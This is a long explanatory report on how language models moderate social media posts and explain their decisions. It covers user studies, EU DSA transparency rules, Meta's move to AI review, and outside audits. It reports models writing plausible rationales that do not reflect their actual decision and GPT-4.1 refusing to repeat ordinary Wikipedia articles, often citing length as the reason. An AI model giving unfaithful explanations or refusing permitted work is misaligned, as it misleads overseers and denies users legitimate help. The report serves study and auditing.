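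The proxy can detect an explanation that is too generic to depend on the decision, but a high score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a model that invents a detailed excuse for each decision would also score well. The prompt also supplied the decision, so the models had no decision process of their own to report. Instructions to ignore personal characteristics or treat everyone equally reduced the difference between groups on this proxy by 78% to 95%. Veldanda points out that the models may have become equally specific for everyone or equally vague, and that people would have to read the explanations to find out which.

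## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Three groups of people receive explanations, each with different needs. A user whose post was removed wants to know what she did wrong or how to challenge the decision. A moderator wants help judging whether the model is right. Someone who reports another person's post wants help making the case for removal.

Most of the explanations researchers have studied did not come from language models. On Reddit, moderators wrote them or bots posted preset messages, and in the survey experiments the researchers wrote them. Only two of the studies below tested explanations from language models. One asked 15 AI researchers for their opinions, and the other gave advice to people reporting illegal posts. Neither tested a model's explanation on a user whose post had just been removed.

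### Do users accept a removal more readily when they know the reason?

Reddit does not automatically tell users that a moderator has removed their post, and moderators choose whether to explain. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after their posts were removed. About 60% thought the removal was unfair, and 24% thought it was fair. About 40% said they had received an explanation.

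People who had received an explanation were more likely to call the removal fair (β = 0.38) and slightly more likely to say they would post in the same community again (β = 0.09). Here β works much like a correlation, where 0 means no association and values further from 0 mean a stronger one.

The link with fairness may have little to do with the explanations. Of the 907 users, 379 did not know about the removal until they received the survey invitation. Few of them could have read an explanation by then, so they probably make up most of the 547 people who did not report one. The comparison is therefore largely between people who had heard from a moderator and people who had only just learned of the removal from the invitation. The researchers adjusted for age, education, gender and history on Reddit, but not for whether users had noticed the removal, even though noticing it was associated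 with seeing it as fair.

A comparison among the 360 users who received explanations avoids this problem. Those who learned something new from the explanation were more likely to call the removal fair (β = 0.20), but no more likely to say they would post again. Whether they thought a person or a bot had sent it made no significant difference. Jhaver and colleagues suggest that this is because moderators often use preset messages, which read much like a bot's.

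In the paper's results, users who had read the guidelines were less likely to see the removal as fair (β = −0.31), although its abstract reports the opposite. Some users complained that moderators had removed posts that followed every rule. The researchers did not check whether the removals were correct, so users who had read the guidelines may have been better at recognising mistaken removals. Only 8.2% of the users invited completed the survey, and people with a grievance may have been keener to reply.

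### Do users break fewer rules afterwards?

Users' later behaviour may not match what they say about a removal. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) studied later behaviour using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received explanations had lower odds of having another post removed, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

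This is encouraging, but moderators did not choose at random which users received an explanation. They may explain more often to users who seem to have made an honest mistake, and those users would probably have done better even without an explanation. Communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules.

Comparing the same users before and after a removal doesn't show what the removal did, because a user who insults someone during a heated argument will probably be calmer the next day whether or not a moderator steps in. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) designed a study of the debating forum r/changemyview to separate the effect of a removal from the effect of having broken the rule. Removal reduced rule-breaking in the short term, but they found no evidence that it improved users' behaviour in other ways.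 Because they studied removal itself, their results don't show what an explanation adds.

Moderators on Reddit often post their explanations publicly, where other users can learn from them. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied this in r/AskReddit and r/science. They compared users who had commented in a thread containing a removal explanation in June 2022 with similar users who had not. The bystanders later posted and interacted more, but the quality of their posts did not significantly improve.

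Even the increase in activity is uncertain. The researchers could not see who had read an explanation, so they counted anyone who had commented in the thread as a bystander. This meant every bystander was active in the community around the date from which the researchers measured the change. They gave each comparison user a random date, when that user might already have lost interest. Matching users on their earlier activity reduces this difference but may not remove it.

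### What do 11.8 million removal messages show?

In the largest study, *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million removal explanations that Reddit moderators and bots addressed to particular users between 2021 and 2025. They asked whether users' later behaviour varied with who sent the message, what rule the user had broken and how the message was worded.

They gave each user a score between 0 and 1 for three kinds of response. Self-censorship means posting much less than before. Its score depends on x, the logarithm of the number of posts after the removal divided by the number before it, counting the removed post:

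x = log[N(after) ÷ (N(before) + 1)]

Self-censorship = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846)))

Resistance means continuing to break rules. Its score depends on r, the number of further removals divided by the total of further removals and other later posts:

Resistance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−20(r − 0.5)))

The paper gives the steepness of this curve as 20 in one place and 0.2 in another, but only 20 fits the near-zero medians it reports. Compliance is what remains when a user does neither:

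Compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

The table applies these formulas to four imaginary users, each with ten posts before the message, including the one that moderators removed.

| User | Other posts afterwards | Further removals | Self-censorship | Resistance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
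| D | 1 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

User B has three more posts removed but gets the same compliance score as user A, who has none removed. User D breaks no further rules but gets the lowest score, because she has nearly stopped posting. "Compliance" in this study therefore mostly means that a user kept posting and had fewer than about half of their later posts removed, which is a poor measure of whether they learned the rule.

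Users who heard from a bot complied the most. Their compliance score was on average 0.078 higher than for users who heard from a shared moderation-team account, and 0.045 higher than for users who heard from an individual moderator. They also self-censored the least. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's message less personally, and that a message from an anonymous team makes an appeal feel hopeless.

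A simpler explanation is that bots and people deal with different users. More than half of the bots' messages were about account problems, compared with only 18% of the teams' messages and 15% of those from individuals. These problems included accounts that were too new or had too little karma (the score users earn from votes). A user whose account is too new doesn't have to learn anything to comply, because the account will soon be old enough.

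The self-censorship score also works poorly for newcomers. Someone with no earlier posts has a baseline of 1, the removed post itself. If she posts once more, her score is as low as user A's. If she never posts again, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The results for newcomers therefore depend heavily on how the analysis treats those who never posted again.

When the researchers compared bots and people within each type of violation, the bots' advantage remained and was larger for serious violations. But a category such as "harmful or illegal content" is broad, and the cases a bot can recognise from keywords probably differ from those that people have to judge. Across all senders, average compliance was 0.77 among users who had posted harmful or illegal content and 0.88 among those who had made formatting mistakes.

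The results on wording are even harder to turn into advice. Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, while messages with a warm tone or causal explanations were associated with less. Of 480 tests of whether the effect of wording depended on the situation, 33 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For instance, words that link the steps of an argument were associated with less resistance after formatting mistakes but more after account problems. This makes some sense, since a user who understands a formatting rule can fix her title, but she can't make her account older.

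Zhou and colleagues call the resistance to long messages an "irony of effort", in which a detailed justification makes the intervention seem more serious and provokes defiance. But moderators may also write at length to users who have already caused trouble, and the researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause. Every removal in the data came with an explanation, so the study also cannot show whether explaining is better than staying silent.

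### What happens when researchers choose the message?

An experiment can avoid the problem of moderators choosing whom to write to. *Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each participant saw a post containing either hate speech or profanity, then a notice that a moderator had removed it. The researchers randomly varied whether the moderator was a person or an algorithm called ModerHate, and whether the notice stated only that the post broke the rules, linked to the community guidelines, or gave the specific reason.

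The table shows how transparent participants found the process, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Notice | Algorithm | Human moderator |
|---|---|---|
| No specific reason | 4.90 | 4.66 |
| Link to the guidelines | 5.00 | 5.02 |
| Specific reason | 5.26 | 5.33 |

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants saw the algorithm as more transparent than the person, but only when the notice gave no further information. Giving a specific reason made both seem more transparent but did not make the decision or the process seem fairer.

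When an algorithm had removed the post, linking to the guidelines lowered the perceived fairness of the decision by 0.28 points and trust in the moderator by 0.26. The link did not lower perceived fairness when the moderator was human. The experiment didn't test why the link had this effect, but people who have to search a long document for the relevant rule may feel that the platform has left them to do its work, especially when no person was involved.

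The participants were bystanders, and someone whose own post was removed may react differently. The removals were also all easy to justify, because the researchers had chosen posts that were clearly hateful or profane. Telling someone that an obviously hateful post was hate speech adds little. An explanation might matter more for a post like the woman's, which quotes a threat someone sent her.

### Does a decision that seems fair have to be fair?

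Opinions about the post mattered more in this experiment than the notice did. Each additional point of agreement with the post, on a seven-point scale, lowered the perceived fairness of its removal by 0.13 points. The predicted gap between someone who completely disagreed with the post and someone who completely agreed is almost 0.8 points, nearly three times the effect of the link.

Other experiments have tested more directly how much it matters whether people agree with a decision. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed US Facebook users moderation decisions randomly attributed to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. People saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but their view of a process depended more on whether they agreed with the decision than on which process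 made it.

People outside the United States also seem to accept decisions under similar conditions. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* reports an experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. In both countries, agreement with the outcome was the most consistent influence on perceived legitimacy, while the source of the decision and the chance to contest it had little effect on their own. Algorithmic decisions that users could contest seemed most legitimate to people who agreed with them but much less legitimate to people who disagreed, so an appeals process may not reassure the people who want to appeal.

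The process still matters to some extent. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), 3,000 Americans considered who should judge whether content is harmfully misleading. They rated experts as more legitimate than ordinary juries or an algorithm. They rated juries of laypeople about as legitimate as experts when the juries were large, knowledgeable, able to discuss the content, and either politically balanced or nationally representative. The bodies were hypothetical, so participants were not reacting to decisions they disliked.

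Huang's goal of decisions that people accept even when they disagree therefore looks hard to reach. The experiments also show why a platform can't use perceived fairness to measure actual fairness. If most users dislike a minority's way of speaking, a system that wrongly removes the minority's posts may seem fair to most people asked.

Explanations can make the problem worse. Suppose a platform removes 100 posts, 30 of them by mistake, and asks the users who posted them whether the decision was fair. The table compares three imaginary notices.

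| Notice | Rightly removed users who call it fair, of 70 | Wrongly removed users who call it fair, of 30 | All who call it fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no reason | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Gives a persuasive reason for every removal | 35 | 15 | 50% |
| Shows how the rule applied to the post | 40 | 1 | 41% |

The persuasive notice gets the best overall score partly because it convinces ten more people that a mistaken decision was right. The third notice is more useful to users because it lets almost everyone who lost a post by mistake tell that something went wrong. A platform that chose notices by average perceived fairness would choose the persuasive kind, which language models can easily write.

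### Do explanations help moderators?

Moderators are better able than users to catch a bad explanation because they can read the policy and overrule the model. Whether they catch it depends partly on how much they trust it.

In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers to rate how useful and trustworthy a system would be if it explained its classifications. The participants then spent up to an hour judging model-written explanations of why posts were or weren't abusive, and rated such systems again. They were not moderators, and on average they rated their own expertise in abusive language at about 2.5 out of 5.

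Usefulness ratings fell by 48% and trustworthiness ratings by 64%. It is clearer that trustworthiness ratings fell than by how much, because the 64% figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. Most participants had started with middling or fairly high scores, so a drop that large would put most of them at the bottom of the five-point scale, but the paper reports that only "above 30%" gave the lowest score.

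The most common complaints were vagueness and faulty logic, such as contradictions. Some participants also noticed cultural stereotypes, which could further harm the people a post targets. But the models were Llama 2 and three older or smaller systems, all far weaker than the ones platforms can use now. The study shows that poor explanations can disappoint people, but it can't show whether explanations from current models would too.

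Judging the explanations was also difficult. The researchers built a reference explanation for each post from existing datasets, and participants rejected 39% of these before considering the models' versions. When asked what makes a good explanation, 73% of participants wanted one that fits human reasoning, while 20% wanted one that reflects the model's reasoning. One participant wanted an explanation to "guide my own reasoning". That preference makes sense for someone who has to decide what an unfamiliar slur means, but a moderator checking for errors also needs to know what the model relied on.

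Di Bonaventura and colleagues also cite a more positive result from Calabrese and colleagues (2024), who found that structured explanations helped social media moderators work faster and resolve some doubtful cases. A structured explanation lists details in a fixed format, such as the group a post targets and the words that attack it, so moderators can find what they need without reading a paragraph.

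Faster decisions are a benefit only if they stay as good. Suppose the model flags the woman's post and highlights "I know where you live" as the threat. A moderator who trusts the highlight can confirm the removal in a few seconds, while one who takes longer might read the next sentence and see that she is quoting someone. Studies of whether explanations help therefore need to include cases in which the model is wrong.

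### What happens when the advice is wrong?

One study looked at people who report illegal content. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms must let people report content they believe is illegal, and a report has to explain why. This is hard for people without legal training, who may recognise a hateful post but not know which law it breaks.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested two kinds of help from language models. They showed 450 people a simulated feed of twelve posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law. The illegal posts involved banned symbols, incitement to crime, hate speech or drug sales. Participants had to report them, choose the law that applied and give their reasons. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

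- The first assistant recommended one law and gave a short reason for it.
- The second recommended nothing and listed arguments for and against several laws.
- The third group chose from the same laws without any assistance.

Each person with an assistant received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. The wrong advice contained one of three kinds of error. If the woman reported the threatening message she received, a near miss might be to suggest the law against inciting others to commit crimes, which is related but doesn't apply. An overbroad error might be to suggest a general law against offensive messages, and an out-of-scope error might be to suggest a law on drug sales.

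When the advice was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against several laws chose the correct law more often than those who saw a single recommendation. Their mistakes were also legally closer to the right answer. The benefit was clearest when the wrong advice was a near miss or too broad, which are the errors a person without legal training is least likely to notice.

The single recommendation's one advantage was that people decided faster when it was correct. But it did not improve the reasons they wrote in their reports, and in some cases it made those reasons worse than the ones written by people with no help. The assistant's short reason may have discouraged people from working out their own. Weak reasons are a problem because they give the platform little to check when it has to act on a report.

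In this experiment, half of the advice on illegal posts was wrong, probably far more than a platform would tolerate. With a more accurate assistant, the single recommendation would mislead fewer people and its speed would matter more. But people might also trust the assistant more after a long run of correct answers, and be less alert when it made a mistake. Sekwenz and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI, especially when the explanations were hard to verify.

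Moderators could use the second design too. For the woman's post, the model could list the threatening words as a reason to remove it and "he sent me" as a reason to apply the exemption, then leave the choice to the moderator. The experiment gives some reason to expect fewer uncritical approvals, but its participants were reporting two posts in a simulated feed. A moderator with hundreds of posts to review might soon stop reading the arguments.

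## Can outsiders check how a platform's models decide?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to account for their moderation. It has made much more information public, but little of it concerns how a particular model reaches its decisions. To find out, outsiders have to question a model themselves or infer this from the posts a platform has restricted.

### What EU law requires

Five provisions of the Act matter most here:

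- Article 14 requires a platform's terms to describe, in clear and unambiguous language, what it restricts and how it moderates, including its use of algorithms and human review.
- Article 15 requires a public report at least once a year. It must describe any automated moderation, its purposes and safeguards, and give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error.
- Article 17 requires a statement of reasons, which is a notice explaining a restriction to the user affected.
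- Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform can't decide complaints by automated means alone.
- Article 24(5) requires platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

Small companies are exempt from several of these duties. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also report every six months and give accuracy figures for each official EU language.

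Article 15 doesn't define an error, so a platform can choose a definition that makes its error rate look low. Suppose a model removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly. If users complain about 50 of those 200 removals and 30 complaints succeed, a platform that counts only successful complaints as errors would report an error rate of 3%, even though 20% of the removals were wrong.

### A lawful explanation for the quoted threat

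Suppose a platform that exempts quoted threats removes the post of the woman who was reporting one, and she lives in the EU. It could send her this statement of reasons:

> We have permanently removed your post "'I know where you live.' This is what he sent me last night" in all countries. Another user reported it, and an automated system assessed it and decided to remove it. The words "I know where you live" suggest that the speaker can find someone and may cause fear. This breaks section 4 of our terms, which prohibits threats. You can complain to us free of charge within six months, and qualified staff will supervise our decision. You can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body or go to court.

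This statement covers everything on Article 17's list: what the platform did and where, the facts it relied on, the role of automation, the clause and why the post breaks it, and the ways to contest the decision. The woman could still object that it isn't specific enough, because Article 17 also requires a statement to be as precise as reasonably possible, and this one doesn't address the exemption that should have protected her.

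Even with a sentence about the exemption, she would not learn:

- whether the "automated system" was a language model or a keyword filter, or which version of it;
- whether the model received the exemption and the rest of the thread;
- whether the stated reason produced the decision, or another model wrote it afterwards;
- how often the system wrongly removes posts like hers.

Her right to complain is probably more useful to her than these details, provided she can explain what happened. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. A user in her position could ask for a review but not show the reviewer the messages that proved her version of events. Two months later the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Both actions concerned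 access and procedure, and the Commission did not test whether a moderation model decides correctly.

### What the public database shows

Each entry in the database records the restriction, the ground for it, the type of content, and whether the platform used automation to find the post and to decide on it. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) analysed 131 million entries from November 2023, soon after the database opened. It found some gains in transparency but serious problems with compliance, because the format left platforms a lot of discretion over what to disclose.

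*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) examines all 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Platforms differed greatly in how much automation they reported and how quickly they acted. The paper also compares the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and finds many inconsistencies, most of them at X. The Commission has since revised the database's format, so the same problems may not persist.

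The database contains neither the posts themselves nor any record of posts that platforms left up, so nobody can use it to calculate a model's precision or recall. This is its main limitation, and better reporting would not remove it. The database also puts all fully automated decisions in one category, whether they came from a language model or a list of banned words. A platform could replace its old classifiers with language models without any visible change in the data.

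### Meta's claim to make fewer errors than people

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in February 2024 that early tests suggested language models could outperform its existing machine-learning systems (Wisniak, *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, 2025). By 2025, it claimed that the models beat human performance in some policy areas (WYSU, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, 2025). In March 2026, it announced that it would rely less on the outside firms that supply its moderators (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026).

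The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that Meta used to send to people. Meta aimed to raise this share to 90% or more for some types of content by the end of the year, according to the summary in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Reports differ on when models took over the first half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the change to 2025, and Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* dates it to 2026.

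Meta denied doing this to save money. It cited tests since March in which language models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations. Ekonomichna Pravda describes these tests as preliminary.

Both figures could be correct even if the models remove more harmless posts than people do. The table shows an imaginary test on 1,000 posts, 300 of which break the rules.

| Reviewer | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed | Total errors |
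|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Language model | 220 | 80 | 24 | 104 |

The model catches 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer errors, but it wrongly removes a fifth more posts. Meta may have counted errors differently, perhaps including only wrongful removals, which would make the 13% figure better news for users.

The average error rate can also fall while accuracy gets worse in some languages. Suppose people make 90 errors on 900 English posts and 10 errors on 100 Hindi posts. A model that makes 72 errors in English and 15 in Hindi on the same posts reduces the total by 13%, from 100 to 87, but makes 50% more errors in Hindi. And if the model reviews twice as many posts as people did, a 13% lower error rate still means 74% more errors.

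### What Meta's employees report

Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the company was moving too fast, that the models removed or hid harmless content, and that Meta had too few ways to measure their performance, which Meta disputes. In November 2026, the Guardian published further anonymous accounts, summarised in Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). Employees said that some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size. They also said that the systems often misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English, and that users who lost a post or account found it much harder to reach anyone who could reverse the decision.

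Employees who deal with failures will see many of them even in a good system, so their accounts can't establish how often the models are wrong. The available counts of complaints can't establish this either. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. That is nearly five times the earlier rate, but the increase may only reflect more people having heard of the group. As Infobae points out, the records don't show that every decision was a mistake or that AI caused it.

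In the same records, users reported appealing in 296 cases. Only 98 of these have a documented response, and it is not known whether people wrote those responses. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires staff to supervise the handling of complaints, but the incidents came from 44 countries, many of which have no such rule.

Meta's published position is that it will put AI first only once the technology consistently outperforms its current methods in every test. People are to keep writing the policies and making the most complex decisions, such as the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. This is a sensible condition, but only Meta can tell whether it has met it. To check the 13% and 10% figures, an outsider would need:

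- Meta's definition of an error, with separate counts of missed violations and wrongful removals;
- the way Meta chose the test posts, and the share of them that broke its rules;
- the source of the correct answers, and how often the people who supplied them disagreed;
- the conditions for the human reviewers, including their training, the time they had and whether they saw the same context as the model;
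- results for each language and policy area, with the number of posts behind each one;
- the version of the model and the policy text it received;
- a random sample of the posts and decisions, for independent people to judge again.

The source of the correct answers matters particularly at Meta, because the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If similar decisions were treated as the correct answers, a model could score well by repeating the reviewers' shared mistakes. The version matters because Meta has told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and results for one may not hold for the other.

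The Digital Services Act provides some of the information outsiders need. It requires Meta to report accuracy figures for EU languages, but not for Hindi or Arabic. The Act's transparency database might show a fall in the share of removals decided by people, but it leaves out the many review requests that end with the post staying up.

### Asking a model the same questions every two weeks

Researchers can test a model without the company's cooperation if the company sells access to it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues, and records how often they refuse. Every week it also submits the articles to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that developers can use to screen text. The articles never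 change, so a lasting change in the results must come from the system being tested.

The table shows the average refusal or flagging rates in 2025. The last column covers articles on subjects that are heavily censored in China.

| System | All articles | Articles on subjects censored in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
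| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

An outside audit can compare a system with its maker's stated policy. OpenAI distinguishes extremely graphic violence from neutral descriptions of violence in context, which it doesn't consider undesirable. Yet 81.5% of the flags from OpenAI's moderation endpoint were for violence, including one on an article about Joe Biden's family that described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. A platform that relied on the endpoint might treat news and history as violations.

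The audit also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from zero to 20%, though the increase came from just two articles. GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% soon afterwards. Texas was passing a law against distributing abortion medication at the time. The researchers suggest that the law and the refusals may be connected, but they have no evidence of this.

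Models answer somewhat at random, so the researchers repeated some of the abortion requests to GPT-4.1 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated article "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular rounds, so a single request every two weeks can miss a model's usual behaviour. The repeats support the conclusion that GPT-4.1 was refusing more articles on abortion, but they can't show how large the increase was because there were no equivalent repeats in the summer.

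Some refusals may be unrelated to the article's subject. GPT-4.1 cited the article's length in 69.8% of its refusals, even though it repeated hundreds of articles longer than some it refused. The refusal rates also exclude answers in which a model altered or shortened the text without saying so. A company could therefore appear to have relaxed its rules when its model had only switched from refusing to making such changes.

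The bigger limitation for social media is that a chatbot's willingness to repeat an article is different from a platform's decision about a user's post. Outsiders can't see the policy prompt and context that Meta's moderation model uses, or submit posts to the model directly. They could publish test posts on Facebook, but realistic threats would break the rules and might frighten people. The results could also depend on the test account's history.

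### Working backwards from restricted posts

Another approach is to study decisions a platform has already made. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (Yadav, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 that Twitter had withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. Researchers in other countries could still read these tweets, which would not have been possible if Twitter had removed them entirely.

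Researchers trained small language models to predict whether a tweet had been withheld and where. The best two had F1 scores of about 0.93 overall. Their scores were highest for France and about 0.86 for India and Russia, which had far fewer examples. GPT-4o, which received no training on these decisions, was right only about 53% of the time.

To find out what the trained models had learned, the researchers calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the words in a post. A word's value is the average change in the model's score when the word is added, taken over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose a model scores an empty post 0.1, "Kashmir" alone 0.3, "protest" alone 0.4, and both together 0.9:

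Value of "Kashmir" = ½ × [(0.3 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.4)] = 0.35

Value of "protest" = ½ × [(0.4 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.45

The two values add up to 0.8, which is the difference between the full post and the empty one.

Some of the influential words matched political events. They included the title of a controversial television series, *After Daesh*, in Turkey in 2017, and the US Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court in Germany and France in 2018. Germany and France had no obvious reason to forbid discussion of an American judge. These words may have been influential because Twitter sometimes withheld whole accounts, so a German block on a far-right account might also cover its posts about US politics. A classifier could then predict restrictions very well by learning the interests of blocked users, without learning the rule behind any restriction.

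Yadav and colleagues concede that the decisions are predictable but "largely unexplained". They asked three language models to explain why tweets should be moderated. Evaluators rated the explanations about 3.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, but they didn't know the real reasons for the decisions, so they could only judge how useful each explanation seemed.

Like the attempt to extract moderators' criteria from Reddit removals, this method finds only correlations. It also can't separate the platform's judgement from a government's, because withholding a tweet in one country often follows a legal demand. The data come from a 1% sample of Twitter and leave out posts that users had since deleted. They contain little of what people in Turkey, Russia or India wrote in their own languages, and they end before platforms began using language models to moderate.

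### Who should be allowed to look inside?

Many of these gaps would close if independent people could examine the moderation system. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), part of an inquiry announced on 1 October 2026, asks for evidence on how the models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when cases should go to a person, and how well the models handle images and less widely used languages. It also asks how platforms should inform users, handle appeals, and test and audit their systems.

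The inquiry has not yet produced recommendations, but the Oversight Board had already called for independent oversight while Meta makes the change, and for enough data to assess the system's performance. In June 2026, it also recommended that Meta explain more clearly why it disables accounts and have people review difficult appeals. The Board's confidential access gives it a better chance than any outside researcher of checking Meta's figures. However, a trust set up by Meta pays for the Board's work, and because the access is confidential, other people mostly cannot check its findings.

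Wisniak, writing for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law in April 2025, found hardly any information on which platforms used language models for moderation. She also knew of no independent research confirming companies' claims about accuracy. The tests on Bluesky posts have since provided some independent evidence about the models, but not about any system that a platform runs. Wisniak suggests that a language model could explain a decision in conversation and let the user appeal before the post comes down. The woman reporting a threat could then supply the missing facts in time, although the delay could be dangerous when a post is a genuine threat.

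The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that helped write the Santa Clara Principles, has long pressed for more disclosure. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (July 2026), York and McSherry argue on its behalf that accountability has to keep pace with automation. They open with a figure on the mistakes of Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content. The figure became public because a whistleblower, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents.

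Platforms object that full disclosure would help people break the rules, and for some information this is true. A spammer who knew the exact score at which a model removes a post could rewrite an advert until it scored just below that. Someone with a copy of the prompt could test thousands of wordings in private. The Digital Services Act partly allows for this. Platforms don't have to send statements of reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, and the largest ones may publish audit reports without information that would endanger their security, as long as regulators receive that information.

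The objection is much weaker for most of what an outsider needs to check Meta's claim. A harasser gains almost nothing from learning how Meta defines an error, how many posts it tested or how often its model wrongly removes Hindi posts. Rule-breakers could learn from error rates where detection is weakest, such as a language in which the model misses most threats. But they can already find this out by posting, while the people they threaten have no comparable way to do so. A platform could publish the rate of wrongful removals for each language and share the details of missed violations only with auditors until it has fixed the problem.

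Posts and prompts are more sensitive, for both security and user privacy. The Act already allows some access to information without requiring its publication. The largest platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request non-public data to study risks to the public. A researcher with a random sample of Meta's decisions and the corresponding posts could have people judge the posts again and calculate the error rates, without revealing the prompt to anyone who might exploit it.

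## How should a claim of better transparency or alignment be tested?

The claim that a new method makes moderation more transparent and aligned contains several smaller claims, and each needs a test that it could fail. A method can agree better with human labels while its explanations get worse, or follow new policies well but make different decisions when someone rewords them. An auditor can estimate a platform's error rates by re-judging a random sample of its decisions, but that would settle only part of the claim.

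| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions match the written policy | People who know the policy label a random sample without seeing the model's decisions | The new method is right no more often than the old one on the same posts |
| The model follows a changed policy | Run the same posts under policies that require different decisions on some of them | Decisions that should change stay the same, or others change too |
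| The model uses context well | Add true, irrelevant and false context to the same posts | True context corrects few decisions, or the other kinds alter many |
| Decisions are consistent | Reword the policy without changing its meaning, and repeat the test after each model update | Many decisions change |
| Rationales are faithful | Change the fact that a rationale cites, and make an irrelevant change as a control | The cited fact affects decisions no more than the irrelevant one |
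| Rationales give the right grounds | People list the rules and exceptions that each case requires | Rationales leave out a required exception |
| Explanations help people | Assign explanations at random, and include mistaken decisions | People get no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones |

The first four claims concern alignment and the last three concern transparency.

The first test works only if the policy makes clear whether the content is allowed. Chance and Chang chose moderation systems with published policies for their study of reclaimed slurs. Llama Guard 3's definition of hate covers content that demeans or dehumanises people, so an affectionate use of a slur should not count. ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs by name but permits positive references to a protected group. A reclaimed slur fits both clauses, so when ShieldGemma flags one, it may be because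 the policy is ambiguous and not because the model failed to follow it.

For the second test, *Alignment Inertia* (2026) offers a useful set of prompts. One contains no policy and shows the model's default. A permissive policy removes only content that explicitly dehumanises people, and a restrictive one removes any slur or offensive language and adds "When in doubt, remove." If the model's decisions barely differ from the default under either policy, it isn't using them. But a model could still pass by learning only how strict each policy is, so a harder pair would mix leniency and strictness, for example by allowing crude insults while banning quoted threats. As with any flip rate, the tester has to count how many of the changes were correct.

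### Which part of the method produced the gain?

Suppose a paper shows that a fine-tuned model given a detailed policy and the thread beats an ordinary model given only the names of the labels. The fine-tuning, the policy, or the thread could explain the improvement. A factorial experiment separates their effects by testing every combination on the same posts. With two versions of each, that makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 systems. The table gives invented results for 1,000 posts.

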